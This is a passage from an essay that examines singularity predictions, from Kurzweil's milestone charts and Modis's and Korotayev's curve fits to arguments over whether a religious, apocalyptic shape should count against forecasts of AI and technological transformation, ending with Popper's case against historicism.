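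Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and finally "The Universe Wakes Up". He places the last two in the future, where Condorcet placed only the last of his ten. The price-performance series for computing covers little more than a century, all of it within the fourth epoch. Nobody has a unit that measures atoms, genomes, brains and computers on one scale, so no curve runs through the epochs that could be extended to the last of them. A section of the book is titled "Intelligence as the Destiny of the Universe", an idea close to the Omega Point on which the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought evolution was converging. Computing could become cheaper whether or not the universe has such a destiny.

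The same gap affects Kurzweil's claims about the overall rate of progress. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess discusses Kurzweil's estimate that the twentieth century's achievements would take only twenty years at the rate of progress in 2000. The same amount of progress would then take fourteen years, and the next seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and infinitely many centuries' worth of such progress would occur before 2028. Bess thinks this literal reading quickly becomes absurd. A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to measure achievements on a common scale, such as how much penicillin counts for or whether the transistor counts for more.

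According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and he expects people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) has the same six epochs and dates. That year, he told the *Guardian* that AI might need a few years beyond 2029 to surpass the best people at some skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, and he predicted a millionfold gain by 2045. Doubling once a year from 2029 to 2045 would yield a factor of about 65,000. A millionfold gain would require faster doubling, better software or far more hardware, and a billionfold gain would require much larger improvements of the same kinds. People will at least be able to check most of the 2029 claim, because it describes something that machines would do.

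### The countdown chart

*The Singularity Is Near* also contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For milestones such as the first multicellular life, the wheel and the printing press, Kurzweil plots how long ago each one happened against how long the next one took to follow. In two versions of the chart, both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line from billions of years ago towards the present, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero.

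Milestones that happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago are separated by gaps of 900, 90 and 9 years, so each gap is nine tenths of the earlier milestone's age. Plotting the gaps against those ages on logarithmic axes gives an exact straight line. The same is true of any list with *k* milestones per factor of ten, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each milestone is then 10^(1/*k*) times as old as the next, and the gap between them is always the fraction 1 − 10^(−1/*k*) of the earlier one's age, or about 54 percent when *k* is three. The gaps shrink to zero at the date from which the author measured the ages, whatever that date was.

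People tend to list more milestones from recent times because recent events are better documented and matter more to us, and we distinguish between them more finely. A historian of life may cover a hundred million years with two entries, while somebody writing about computers would never skip from 1900 to 1995. A straight line on the chart may therefore come entirely from how people choose milestones.

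Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a similar objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line, and it pointed to a singularity happening at that time. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, would have found the same had he lived to draw the chart in 1800. When he reposted the essay twenty years later, Kelly added that the singularity still looked to him like an ongoing illusion.

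Kelly's explanation mixes two effects. An exponential curve on ordinary axes seems to shoot up near its right-hand edge wherever one stops drawing, because the vertical scale has to fit the last value. A logarithmic axis removes this illusion. The countdown chart already has logarithmic axes, and its problem is that every age is measured from the present and the events were chosen from a present-day viewpoint.

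Franklin's chart also can't be reconstructed by cutting a modern list off at 1800. The remaining entries would still be the ones that mattered to somebody in 2000. A fair test needs a list that someone really made in the eighteenth century, and Condorcet left one. He named the events that divide his epochs, and with rough modern dates for them, measured from 1794, the later epochs come out like this:

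| Epoch begins with | Years before 1794 | Years until the next epoch | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the sciences in Alexander's time (323 BC) | 2,116 | 822 | 39% |
| Decline of ancient science (about 500) | 1,294 | 600 | 46% |
| Revival around the Crusades (about 1100) | 694 | 350 | 50% |
| Printing (about 1450) | 344 | 187 | 54% |
| Descartes's *Discourse* (1637) | 157 | 155 | 99% |

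Plotted on Kurzweil's axes, Condorcet's epochs get shorter as they approach 1794. The last gap takes up almost all the time left before that date because his tenth epoch begins with the French Republic of 1792, under which he was writing. Five gaps are too few for estimating a date, though some of the pattern may be real, since knowledge probably was growing faster in his day than in Alexander's. But the shape of his list would have suggested a singularity two years ahead that did not happen.

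In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that his metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, and not to a point of infinity. That doesn't rule out that the line on the chart ends near our own time only because we drew it. But he derived his date of 2045 from the capacity of computers, so he could give up the countdown chart and keep the date.

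### The man who supplied the data

The dates for Kurzweil's "canonical milestones" came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster who has since objected to how Kurzweil used them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) reported that the fourteen lists he had collected were weaker than Kurzweil's charts suggested. One list had no dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some data came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only one list, Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists as though it were a new one, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

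Modis pooled 302 milestones and looked for clusters in a histogram with logarithmic time buckets, which makes an evenly spaced result on a logarithmic scale more likely. Averaging the dates within clusters also placed the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 55 million years ago, about eleven million years too late, because its cluster included later events.

Modis wanted the milestones to measure complexity. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so the change is a constant divided by the gap. He therefore calculates change from the gaps rather than measuring it separately, and any error in the choice of dates carries over to it.

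He fitted two curves to the result. An exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The other curve, the bell-shaped rate of change of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, grows quickly in the middle and levels off at a ceiling, put them in 2033 and 2078. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had already preferred the logistic forecast, partly on grounds of common sense, and had concluded that complexity was growing at its fastest rate. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same data can be read as the first half of a logistic curve or as a run-up to a singularity.

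Twenty years later, in his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that the exponential had predicted three milestones by then and that he had seen none. That counts against the exponential, although Modis had forecast their absence and was also judging whether they had occurred. The logistic curve hasn't done well either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts AI as the latest milestone, with the next due around 2050. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted, and groups it with big data and social media. In 2012, however, he had used someone's wish to put Facebook on the list as an example of how recent events look bigger than they are.

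The dates of older entries have changed as well. The list Kurzweil used dates the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago. The 2026 list reverses their order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. The new curve fits the new dates very well. If a smooth curve fits whichever dates one uses, the fit is poor evidence that the dates are right.

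Modis also holds that every natural growth process levels off, and that an exponential is only the early part of an S-curve. This is plausible for anything that uses up a finite resource, but it doesn't determine where the ceiling is. In 2012 he expected internet use outside America and the European Union to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, and to stay low for some time before a new wave of growth. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's population was online. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. Intel's Poulson chip, his latest data point, had about 3 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion. Because he assumed that the curve was symmetric and it seemed to have reached its middle, he put the end of the universe roughly 15 billion years away. A forecaster who fits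 an S-curve to data from before the bend is assuming a ceiling, much as Kurzweil assumes there is none nearby.

Modis himself gave one of the clearest statements of the selection effect. In an "afterthought" to the 2012 chapter, he asked whether milestones only seem to crowd together toward the present because collective memory retains fewer events from the more distant past. He wrote that this alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern, but he did not pursue the question and continued to fit curves.

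### Do independent lists rescue the pattern?

The best defence of the milestone charts is that people who worked separately got the same result. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) says that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently placed a decisive turn in history near the middle of this century.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, examined this claim and found it partly wrong. Of the researchers Nazaretyan names, only the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had calculated a singularity from his list, and he got 2004. Korotayev, who studies the mathematics of long-run history, then did a new calculation. He took Modis's list as Kurzweil had used it, and replaced the gap after each milestone with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. The curve that fitted best was

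rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

In 1829, for example, when 200 years remained, the rate was about one milestone per century, and with 2,000 years remaining it was about one per millennium. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil was wrong to call the pattern exponential. The equation accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate. Panov's list gave almost the same equation, with a constant of 1.886 and a date of 2027.

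The agreement impressed Korotayev, who had doubted both lists until he saw it. Modis and Panov hadn't known of each other's work and shared no sources. Their entries also differ a great deal. Korotayev found only one milestone, the origin of life, that both lists name and date in roughly the same way, and he calls the match between them "really weak" for most of the period between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans.

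He takes this as a sign that they had found the same law by different routes. But if history had about twenty-five decisive events, two careful researchers should have picked many of the same ones. The lists share their spacing, which a common habit of selection would produce without any agreement about events. In Modis's list, every gap is between a third and three quarters of the time then remaining until 2029. Korotayev's constant can be estimated without looking at the events. If 27 entries run from ten billion years to 34 years before 2029, and the time remaining shrinks by the same factor from each entry to the next, each gap is 53 percent of the time remaining. The rate of events is then 1.9 divided by that time, close to his 2.054.

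The near-perfect fit is less impressive for the same reason. Random dates with the same average number in each tenfold span of time would typically give a fit of 95 percent or better, because the gaps range from decades to billions of years and a twofold difference in a gap hardly shows. The real lists are more regular than random dates, as one would expect from authors who try to leave no period empty.

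The best fit to Modis's list gives 2029, although he measured from 2000. The list has only one step between 50 years ago and 5 years ago, where its usual density would give nearly three. People probably need a few decades to decide which recent events mattered, so the list has too few recent steps, which makes the best-fit date later. If so, a similar list made in 2100 would give a date some decades after 2100, whereas a result of 2029 again would be a success for Korotayev.

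World population is Korotayev's strongest evidence, because the data don't depend on anyone's selection of events. Von Foerster's curve has the same form and nearly the same date, 2027, and demographers' estimates fit it well for many centuries before about 1970. So at least one measured quantity did accelerate, and a plausible cause is that more people meant more inventors, whose inventions allowed the Earth to feed more people. Korotayev says he wouldn't take the matching dates too seriously, and that they involve a good deal of coincidence.

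He also cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by about the same factor, roughly 2.8, from each of Panov's milestones in human history to the next. If population is inversely proportional to the time left until 2027, and that time shrinks by about the same factor from each milestone to the next, then population has to grow by a roughly constant factor between milestones. Any list of events with that spacing would give such a result, so it isn't evidence of a link between the two series.

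Korotayev interprets 2029 as a turning point after which change slows down, rather than as a singularity. His reasons are that population growth left the hyperbolic pattern in the early 1970s and that technology and the economy, he thinks, have been slowing since about then. (Total population didn't fall below von Foerster's curve until about two decades later.) A real quantity can't grow at an infinite rate, so its growth must depart from a hyperbola before that point, and a turning point is a sensible interpretation. It was right for population. But the milestone rate may describe only how people write lists. In that case, no underlying trend has to change in the 2020s, and the lists are no better evidence for a slowdown than for an explosion.

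His own dates have since changed. In an interview in HSE University's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he says that a singularity occurred in 2018 and that we now live in a decelerating world. He expects another wave of acceleration to begin in 2030 and lead to a singularity in 2106, give or take twenty or thirty years.

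## Eschatology: does a religious shape count against a prediction?

Eschatology is a doctrine of the last things, in which history ends in judgement, salvation or destruction. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for unveiling and first meant a text that reveals God's hidden plan, such as the Book of Revelation. Most people now use it for the catastrophe that such texts describe. Millenarianism is the belief that a long age of happiness on earth is about to begin. It is named after the thousand years for which Christ reigns with his saints in the twentieth chapter of Revelation.

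The historian Norman Cohn used a wider definition in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), calling a movement millenarian if it expected a salvation that was collective, on this earth, soon, total and brought about by supernatural means. Kurzweil's singularity would affect everybody, begin on earth, arrive within decades and change nearly everything. It differs from Cohn's description only in that Kurzweil expects engineers to bring it about. Critics of such predictions often point out that the outcome resembles a religious one, but it isn't obvious that we can learn anything from the resemblance when the supposed cause is so different.

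### Progress as a hope for the end of history

Karl Löwith's *Meaning in History* (1949) makes the best-known argument that progress is a religious idea in disguise. Löwith, a German philosopher of Jewish descent, wrote the book in exile in the United States.

Löwith's *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a short paper that preceded the book, starts with the Greeks, who expected the future to follow the same pattern as the past. The historian Polybius thought one could predict the decline of a state because constitutions changed in a natural cycle. He admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, after Carthage fell, that Rome would one day meet the same fate. The Hebrew prophets and the early Christians instead expected a future fulfilment that would give meaning to everything before it. History became "a prophecy in reverse", in which past events matter as preparation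 for what is coming.

Löwith argued that eighteenth-century writers dropped God from this account but kept the expectation of fulfilment. His main example is Voltaire. Bishop Bossuet's 1681 history of the world ran from the creation to Charlemagne and explained events by divine providence. Voltaire began his own history where Bossuet's ended and replaced providence with human reason.

According to McKinnell's *Nec Spe Nec Metu*, Löwith thought that Augustine had kept the rise and fall of empires separate from the history of salvation, and that the trouble began when people looked for salvation in politics. Löwith did not recommend a return to Christianity, however. He preferred the Stoic maxim "neither hope nor fear", which gives McKinnell's chapter its title, so his criticism applies to predictions of doom as much as to predictions of abundance.

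In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), the political philosopher Eric Voegelin dated the change to the twelfth century. By his account, the early Church had trouble with people who expected the thousand-year reign at any moment. Augustine dismissed their beliefs as "ridiculous fables" and said that the reign was the present life of the Church. Eusebius, a bishop in the time of Constantine, had identified the peace of the Roman Empire with the peace foretold in scripture. Augustine checked this claim against the facts and replied that there were still wars.

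Joachim of Flora, an Italian abbot, broke with Augustine by dividing history into an age of the Father, an age of the Son and a coming age of the Spirit, whose leader would appear by 1260. Voegelin found the same scheme in Comte's three stages, in Marx's path from primitive communism through class society to final communism, and in the Nazi "Third Reich". He also traced to Joachim the modern figures of the leader and the prophet who knows history's course, and the idea of a community so perfect it needs no institutions. Voegelin called this "immanentizing the eschaton", which means trying to achieve within history a perfection that Christianity had placed beyond it.

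Having three stages is poor evidence that a prediction descends from Joachim. Anyone who thinks the present is a time of transition will describe a before, a now and an after, and Voegelin counted even the division of history into ancient, medieval and modern as a version of Joachim's scheme. Condorcet's ten epochs and Kurzweil's six don't fit that scheme, although both lists end in a transformed world. A claim to know the whole course of history is better evidence, because people are less likely to arrive at it by chance.

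### Blumenberg's reply

Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, thought Löwith was wrong about the origin of the idea of progress. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966, Blumenberg (1983) argued that the Last Judgement breaks into history from outside, while a believer in progress extends something already happening into a future that people will make for themselves. By the time Europeans began to believe in progress, the end of the world was for most of them "an aggregate of terror and dread", and it's hard to see how that dread could have turned into confidence in science.

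Blumenberg found more likely sources for the idea of progress in the experience of scholars. One was astronomy, where accuracy depends on how much time separates the observations. The positions of the stars drift by about 1.4 degrees a century. If an astronomer compares his measurements with some made 150 years earlier, and the combined error is a quarter of a degree, his estimate of the drift will be off by about 12 percent. Over 1,500 years, the same error would put the estimate off by only about 1 percent. An astronomer who understood this knew, without needing theology, that his results depended on earlier observers and that his successors would do better.

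Another source was a seventeenth-century argument about whether modern literature could equal that of Greece and Rome. Those who said it could had to stop treating ancient works as permanent models.

Blumenberg thought the idea of endless progress grew out of disappointment. Descartes had hoped to complete physics and medicine within his own lifetime. When such early hopes failed, people extended the schedule, eventually without limit. Blumenberg considered endless progress morally safer than progress toward a final goal, because people who believe they know where history ends can use that belief to justify treating everyone else as a means of getting there.

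Condorcet and Comte both claimed far more than that knowledge accumulates. Blumenberg explained this by arguing that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole was about. Later thinkers gave up the Christian answer but still felt obliged to answer the question, so they stretched a modest idea about knowledge into a law covering everything. Blumenberg called this "reoccupying" a position that theology had left. He agreed with Löwith that the grand theories of progress took something from Christianity, but he thought it was a question rather than a belief.

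Blumenberg also asked what it would take to prove that an idea is secularised theology. His model was the seizure of church property, where the accuser has to identify the property and show that the church owned it and that somebody else took it. Providence fails the ownership test because Christian writers had borrowed it from the Stoics. Blumenberg also charged Löwith with "substantialism", the assumption that an idea stays the same while its wording changes. Detlaf defends Löwith against that charge in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*.

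Direct borrowing from Christian thought, such as Voltaire's use of Bossuet, supports Löwith. Turgot is another example, since he lectured on the benefits of Christianity only months before his lecture on the progress of the human mind. Confidence in growing knowledge among people who had no biblical expectations would support Blumenberg. The Roman Stoic Seneca wrote in the first century that people of a later age would be amazed at how little his contemporaries knew about comets. But he also believed that the world was periodically destroyed and renewed, so he expected knowledge to grow without expecting history to reach a fulfilment.

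One Roman is weak evidence, but his combination of beliefs is what we would expect if Löwith and Blumenberg were each right about a different part. Scholars' own experience is enough to suggest open-ended improvement, while the biblical tradition is the more likely source of the idea that improvement has an endpoint. Chinese astronomers kept records for many centuries without any biblical expectation of an end, so their writings about their successors would test this better than rereading Condorcet.

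Kurzweil's chart of computing prices extends a measured series, which is the kind of prediction Blumenberg thought legitimate. But Kurzweil also answers the question about history as a whole when he predicts a last epoch in which the universe wakes up.

### From the Omega Point to artificial intelligence

Teilhard de Chardin openly linked evolution to the last things. He finished *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, but his superiors in the Catholic Church forbade him to publish it, and it came out in 1955, after his death. In it he described a growing layer of thought around the earth, the noosphere, which would eventually converge on the Omega Point, a final unity that he identified with Christ. Teilhard asked readers to treat the book purely as science, but he also held that Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself. This is literal teleology, because the end helps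 cause the process that leads to it.

Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, compares Teilhard's six stages (the formation of the earth, life, brains, humankind, the noosphere and cosmic consciousness) with Kurzweil's six epochs and finds that they match almost perfectly. The early match is unimpressive, because anyone who lists events in order will put matter before life and life before brains. The middle stages match only loosely, since Teilhard's noosphere begins with the first human thought, while Kurzweil's fifth epoch lies in the future. The endings are much closer. Kurzweil wrote that the awakened universe would approach the traditional attributes of God without quite reaching them.

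Wiley finds it significant that Kurzweil never mentions Teilhard in *The Singularity Is Near*, but a mention would have been better evidence of borrowing. Even if Kurzweil did borrow from Teilhard, their mechanisms would still differ, because Kurzweil's feedback loop relies only on earlier causes.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the connection back much further. In Vox's summary of his account, medieval Christians came to believe that technology could restore the perfection Adam had before the fall. The ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena called the mechanical arts a link with the divine. Monasteries became centres of engineering and produced the first known water wheel driven by the tide. This history shows that people can have religious reasons for building a machine, but those reasons have no bearing on whether it works.

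In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by roboticists with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both contain a sharply divided world, unhappiness with life in the body, and the promise of a coming realm where people receive new and better bodies, which in the roboticists' books means new hardware for human minds. He also argued that such promises helped the field win prestige and money.

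Vox matches current talk about AI with the four last things of Christian teaching: death, judgement, heaven and hell. Technologists hope to escape death by uploading their minds, speak of AI as a perfect judge of what is best, and say that AGI will bring salvation if it goes well and doom if it goes badly. Some have noticed the parallel themselves, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wondered in 2023 whether much of the enthusiasm for AGI came from "misplaced religious impulses". Vox adds that there is nothing wrong with an idea being religious, and that the point of the history is to show that other visions of technology are available. That is a good reason to think harder about what to build, but not to raise or lower the probability that AGI will arrive.

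The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the race to build AGI grew out of a bundle of movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, whose roots they traced to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued separately that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined use to test it for. This second argument would be just as strong if the idea of AGI had no link to eugenics.

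The dispute has continued along the same lines. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) treats the futures that technology billionaires describe as promises of transcendence, but it also argues on physical grounds that many of them won't work. On the other side, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an apocalyptic title, but the title states a conditional prediction, which the book bases on claims about how companies train AI systems. Early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay about the dangers of AI that warned against thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. He evidently believed that the substance of the warnings didn't depend on the religious manner.

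Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is more sceptical. It lists ways technology was supposed to ruin civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately, but many readers will take such a list as a reason to skip that evaluation.

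### The debunking argument

Stated as an argument, the list comes to this:

1. Predictions that technology will destroy or perfect the world resemble apocalypses.
2. Apocalypses have always failed to come.
3. So we should discount the predictions about technology.

Some of the resemblance between technological predictions and religious eschatology comes from their shared subject. Astronomers expect the brightening sun to make the earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and the Second Letter of Peter says the elements will melt in the heat. The similarity is no reason to doubt the astronomers, because any prediction that everyone will die has to resemble other predictions that everyone will die. Features that the subject doesn't require are more informative, such as a date within the author's lifetime or a special role for the author's own group. These deserve suspicion, though a small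 group of researchers who expect to build a powerful machine soon may include both just by describing their work.

Palladium argues that the resemblance to religion is not close, because millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia rather than destruction. It also finds that popular fear of a technological apocalypse began only after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals had worried that Britain's coal would run out, but few other people did. A deep-seated appetite for doom doesn't explain this timing well. The simpler explanation that people began to fear modern weapons after seeing what they did fits better.

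The Last Judgement has not happened, but it is harder to tell whether technological predictions of apocalypse have failed, because many were conditional. The prediction that a nuclear war would kill everyone, for example, has not been tested because there has been no such war. Other warnings may have helped to prevent what they described. Palladium notes that fear of modern weapons led statesmen to found the League of Nations and limit warships by treaty. It also notes that people who expected cities to be bombed correctly predicted the form the bombing would take but exaggerated its effects.

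H. G. Wells had similarly mixed success. *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a world war fought with atomic bombs, followed by a world government and an age of plenty. The story follows the religious pattern of apocalypse and millennium, but Wells correctly predicted atomic bombs thirty-one years before they were used.

Some endpoints that people predicted in religious tones have also arrived. In 1801 Edward Jenner, who had introduced vaccination, wrote that the annihilation of smallpox "must be the final result" of the practice. He named no conditions, so this was a prophecy. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

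If a prediction of human extinction ever comes true, nobody will be left to record it. Imagine that someone on each of a hundred planets predicts extinction by a certain date. Whether the prediction comes true on one planet or on fifty, historians on the surviving planets will find only failed predictions.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Someone who survives a firing squad may reasonably suspect that the guns weren't loaded, even though he couldn't have noticed anything if he had died. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that extinction is rare, since more of the historians live in the safer group of planets. The problem also applies only to predictions that everybody will die. People would have been alive to report a predicted utopia, or a disaster that killed a third of the population, so a forecaster can still learn from how seldom those predictions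 came true.

In a 2024 post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked how comparing the fear of AI with old panics over coffee was supposed to work as an argument. One failed warning shows that warnings can fail, which nobody denied. Showing that they usually fail would take a fair sample, and people cite the coffee panic because it failed. Someone with the opposite opinion could just as easily collect warnings that people wrongly ignored. Alexander's objection is correct against an anecdote, but it doesn't answer someone who offers a large class of cases and claims to have left none out.

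### Which cases count as similar?

Writers on the forum LessWrong and the blog Overcoming Bias argued about whether a religious shape counts against a prediction, mostly between 2008 and 2010. Forecasters take the "outside view" when they estimate a result from how similar cases turned out, without studying the details of the new one. This often works very well. In a 1994 study, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 56. A student who ignored her own plan and asked how late other people had been would have made a better estimate.

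In January 2010 a LessWrong member who wrote as "taw" put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave the class a success rate of zero. But a past rate of zero doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes, or about half a percent after two hundred failures. Even that estimate assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones.

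Robin Hanson had also taken an outside view of the singularity, in 2008, but reached a very different result. His reference class was the few occasions when growth had sped up dramatically, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Each of those did bring a new world, so Hanson considered another such change quite plausible.

Yudkowsky replied to this style of argument in "Outside View as Conversation-Halter" (2010). He accepted that the method works for student theses, where the same process produces the new case and the old ones, but thought it breaks down when the new case differs from every precedent more than the precedents differ from one another. He argued that people then choose whichever reference class gives the answer they want, and end the discussion by saying they are taking the outside view when they should be defending that choice. A critic can fairly answer that people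 with bad predictions also say their case is unlike any other. The claim to be exceptional therefore needs its own support, and the obvious place to look for it is the mechanism behind the prediction.

One way to settle the choice is to ask why the earlier predictions failed. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from a verse in the Book of Daniel that mentions 2,300 days. He took the days as years and counted from 457 BC, which gives 1843, or 1844 after correcting for the lack of a year zero. His followers waited for the last time on 22 October 1844. Miller's arithmetic was fine, but the prediction failed because the verse had no connection with what would happen in 1844.

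A prediction about AI belongs with Miller's if its author would have made it regardless of the state of the technology. If the author derived it from measurements of what machines can do, it belongs with other extrapolations of technical trends, some of which have been right and others wrong. Two predictions of AGI by 2035 can therefore belong in different classes, as can two predictions that it will never arrive.

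### What an origin can and can't show

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. Even if Löwith's thesis were entirely correct as history, it would not settle whether knowledge will keep growing. In *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, Gordon (2019) asks what a genealogy of modern ideas can and cannot accomplish.

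Comparing a prediction to religious belief can weaken one kind of evidence for it, the agreement of the people who believe it. If a thousand engineers believe AGI is near, we would normally count their agreement as evidence. If we learn that most of them hold the belief because it comforts them, their agreement is much weaker evidence. But this only removes a reason to believe the prediction, so the probability should fall to what the other evidence supports, and no lower. The same applies to the agreement of people who find it comforting to think that life will go on much as before. The ancient belief in cycles, which Löwith preferred, was comforting too, and it is no better supported by evidence than the belief in progress.

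A resemblance to eschatology can also serve as ordinary statistical evidence, and its strength depends on how common the resemblance is among true predictions and among false ones. Suppose that people have made 1,000 predictions of a decisive change through technology, and that 100 of them are true. Without any other information, a given prediction has a 10 percent chance of being true. Now suppose we learn that it has an apocalyptic shape, as do 540 of the 900 false predictions, or 60 percent. How much this changes the 10 percent depends on how many of the 100 true predictions have the same shape.

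| Share of true predictions with an apocalyptic shape | True predictions with that shape | All predictions with that shape | Chance that such a prediction is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 570 | 5% |
| 60% | 60 | 600 | 10% |
| 90% | 90 | 630 | 14% |

The resemblance lowers the probability that a prediction is true only if it is more common among false predictions than among true ones. In the top row it halves the odds, because 30 percent of true predictions have it, compared with 60 percent of false ones. In the middle row it makes no difference, because the two rates are equal.

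Nobody has these percentages for real predictions. To get them, a historian would have to collect predictions without knowing how they turned out, then have other people judge whether each has a religious shape. My numbers are only an illustration, so it is better to treat the direction of the effect as uncertain than to assume the top row. Dated predictions with a chosen group of survivors are probably mostly false, and the discount for them is probably large. For predictions that merely describe an enormous change, it may be close to zero. A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the 10 percent came from a tally of failed apocalypses, it already accounts for the resemblance to an apocalypse, which can't lower it again.

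### When the date passes

People who think of AI predictions as a religion often say that believers will never admit a failure. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a group led by Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. She said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood before dawn on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers. Researchers joined the group by pretending to believe.

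The book describes how the group waited through the night for a saucer that never came. Shortly before five in the morning, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy couldn't easily admit that it was false, so they looked for new converts, whose agreement would make it seem true. The researchers expected believers to seek converts only where they had one another's support, and reported that followers who spent the night alone mostly lost their faith.

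In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, using newly available papers from Festinger's archive. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts before the flood was due and soon stopped afterwards, Martin took back the prophecy, and her followers drifted apart. He also reports that the researchers influenced the group they were observing. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, and some of the researchers made up psychic messages. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

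If he is right about the documents, the study can't support a general rule about believers, and the researchers' interference alone would be damaging enough. It doesn't follow that believers generally do give up, since people's responses to a failed prophecy evidently vary a good deal. Martin went on publishing messages from higher beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra, so she seems to have given up the flood prediction but not her belief in the beings. Some of Miller's followers decided that he had the right date but the wrong event, and founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 that about a hundred members of an American church had spent forty-two days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. The members came out with their faith intact but made little effort to convert anyone.

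Martin's message about the light turned a prophecy into a conditional prediction after the date had passed, when it could no longer be wrong. A forecaster has to state the conditions beforehand, and a miss should then reduce trust in the method. Suppose that one method gives a 70 percent chance of AGI by 2030, another gives 20 percent, and you trust them equally. If 2030 ends without AGI, the first method had given that result a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.8. Your trust in the first should fall from 50 percent to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27 percent. The miss is a reason to trust the first method less, but not to discard it.

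## Popper's case against foretelling history

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected long-range prophecies about society, whatever their source, arguing that no scientific method could support them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used "historicism" for the view that the main job of the social sciences is to predict history, and that they can do so by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends underneath events.

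Historicists need not believe in progress. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, counts Comte, Hegel and Marx among the optimists whom Popper attacked, and Plato and Oswald Spengler, author of *The Decline of the West*, among the pessimists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes historicism as the belief that history necessarily develops towards a determinate end. Popper's own definition also covers anyone who thinks civilisations will rise and fall forever.

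Popper thought the belief that history follows a fixed course was dangerous as well as wrong. If the next stage is fixed, politics can only ease its arrival, and people who claim to know what is coming have an excuse to force it on everyone else. Because a dangerous belief can still be true, Popper needed a separate argument that this one was false.

### Laws and trends

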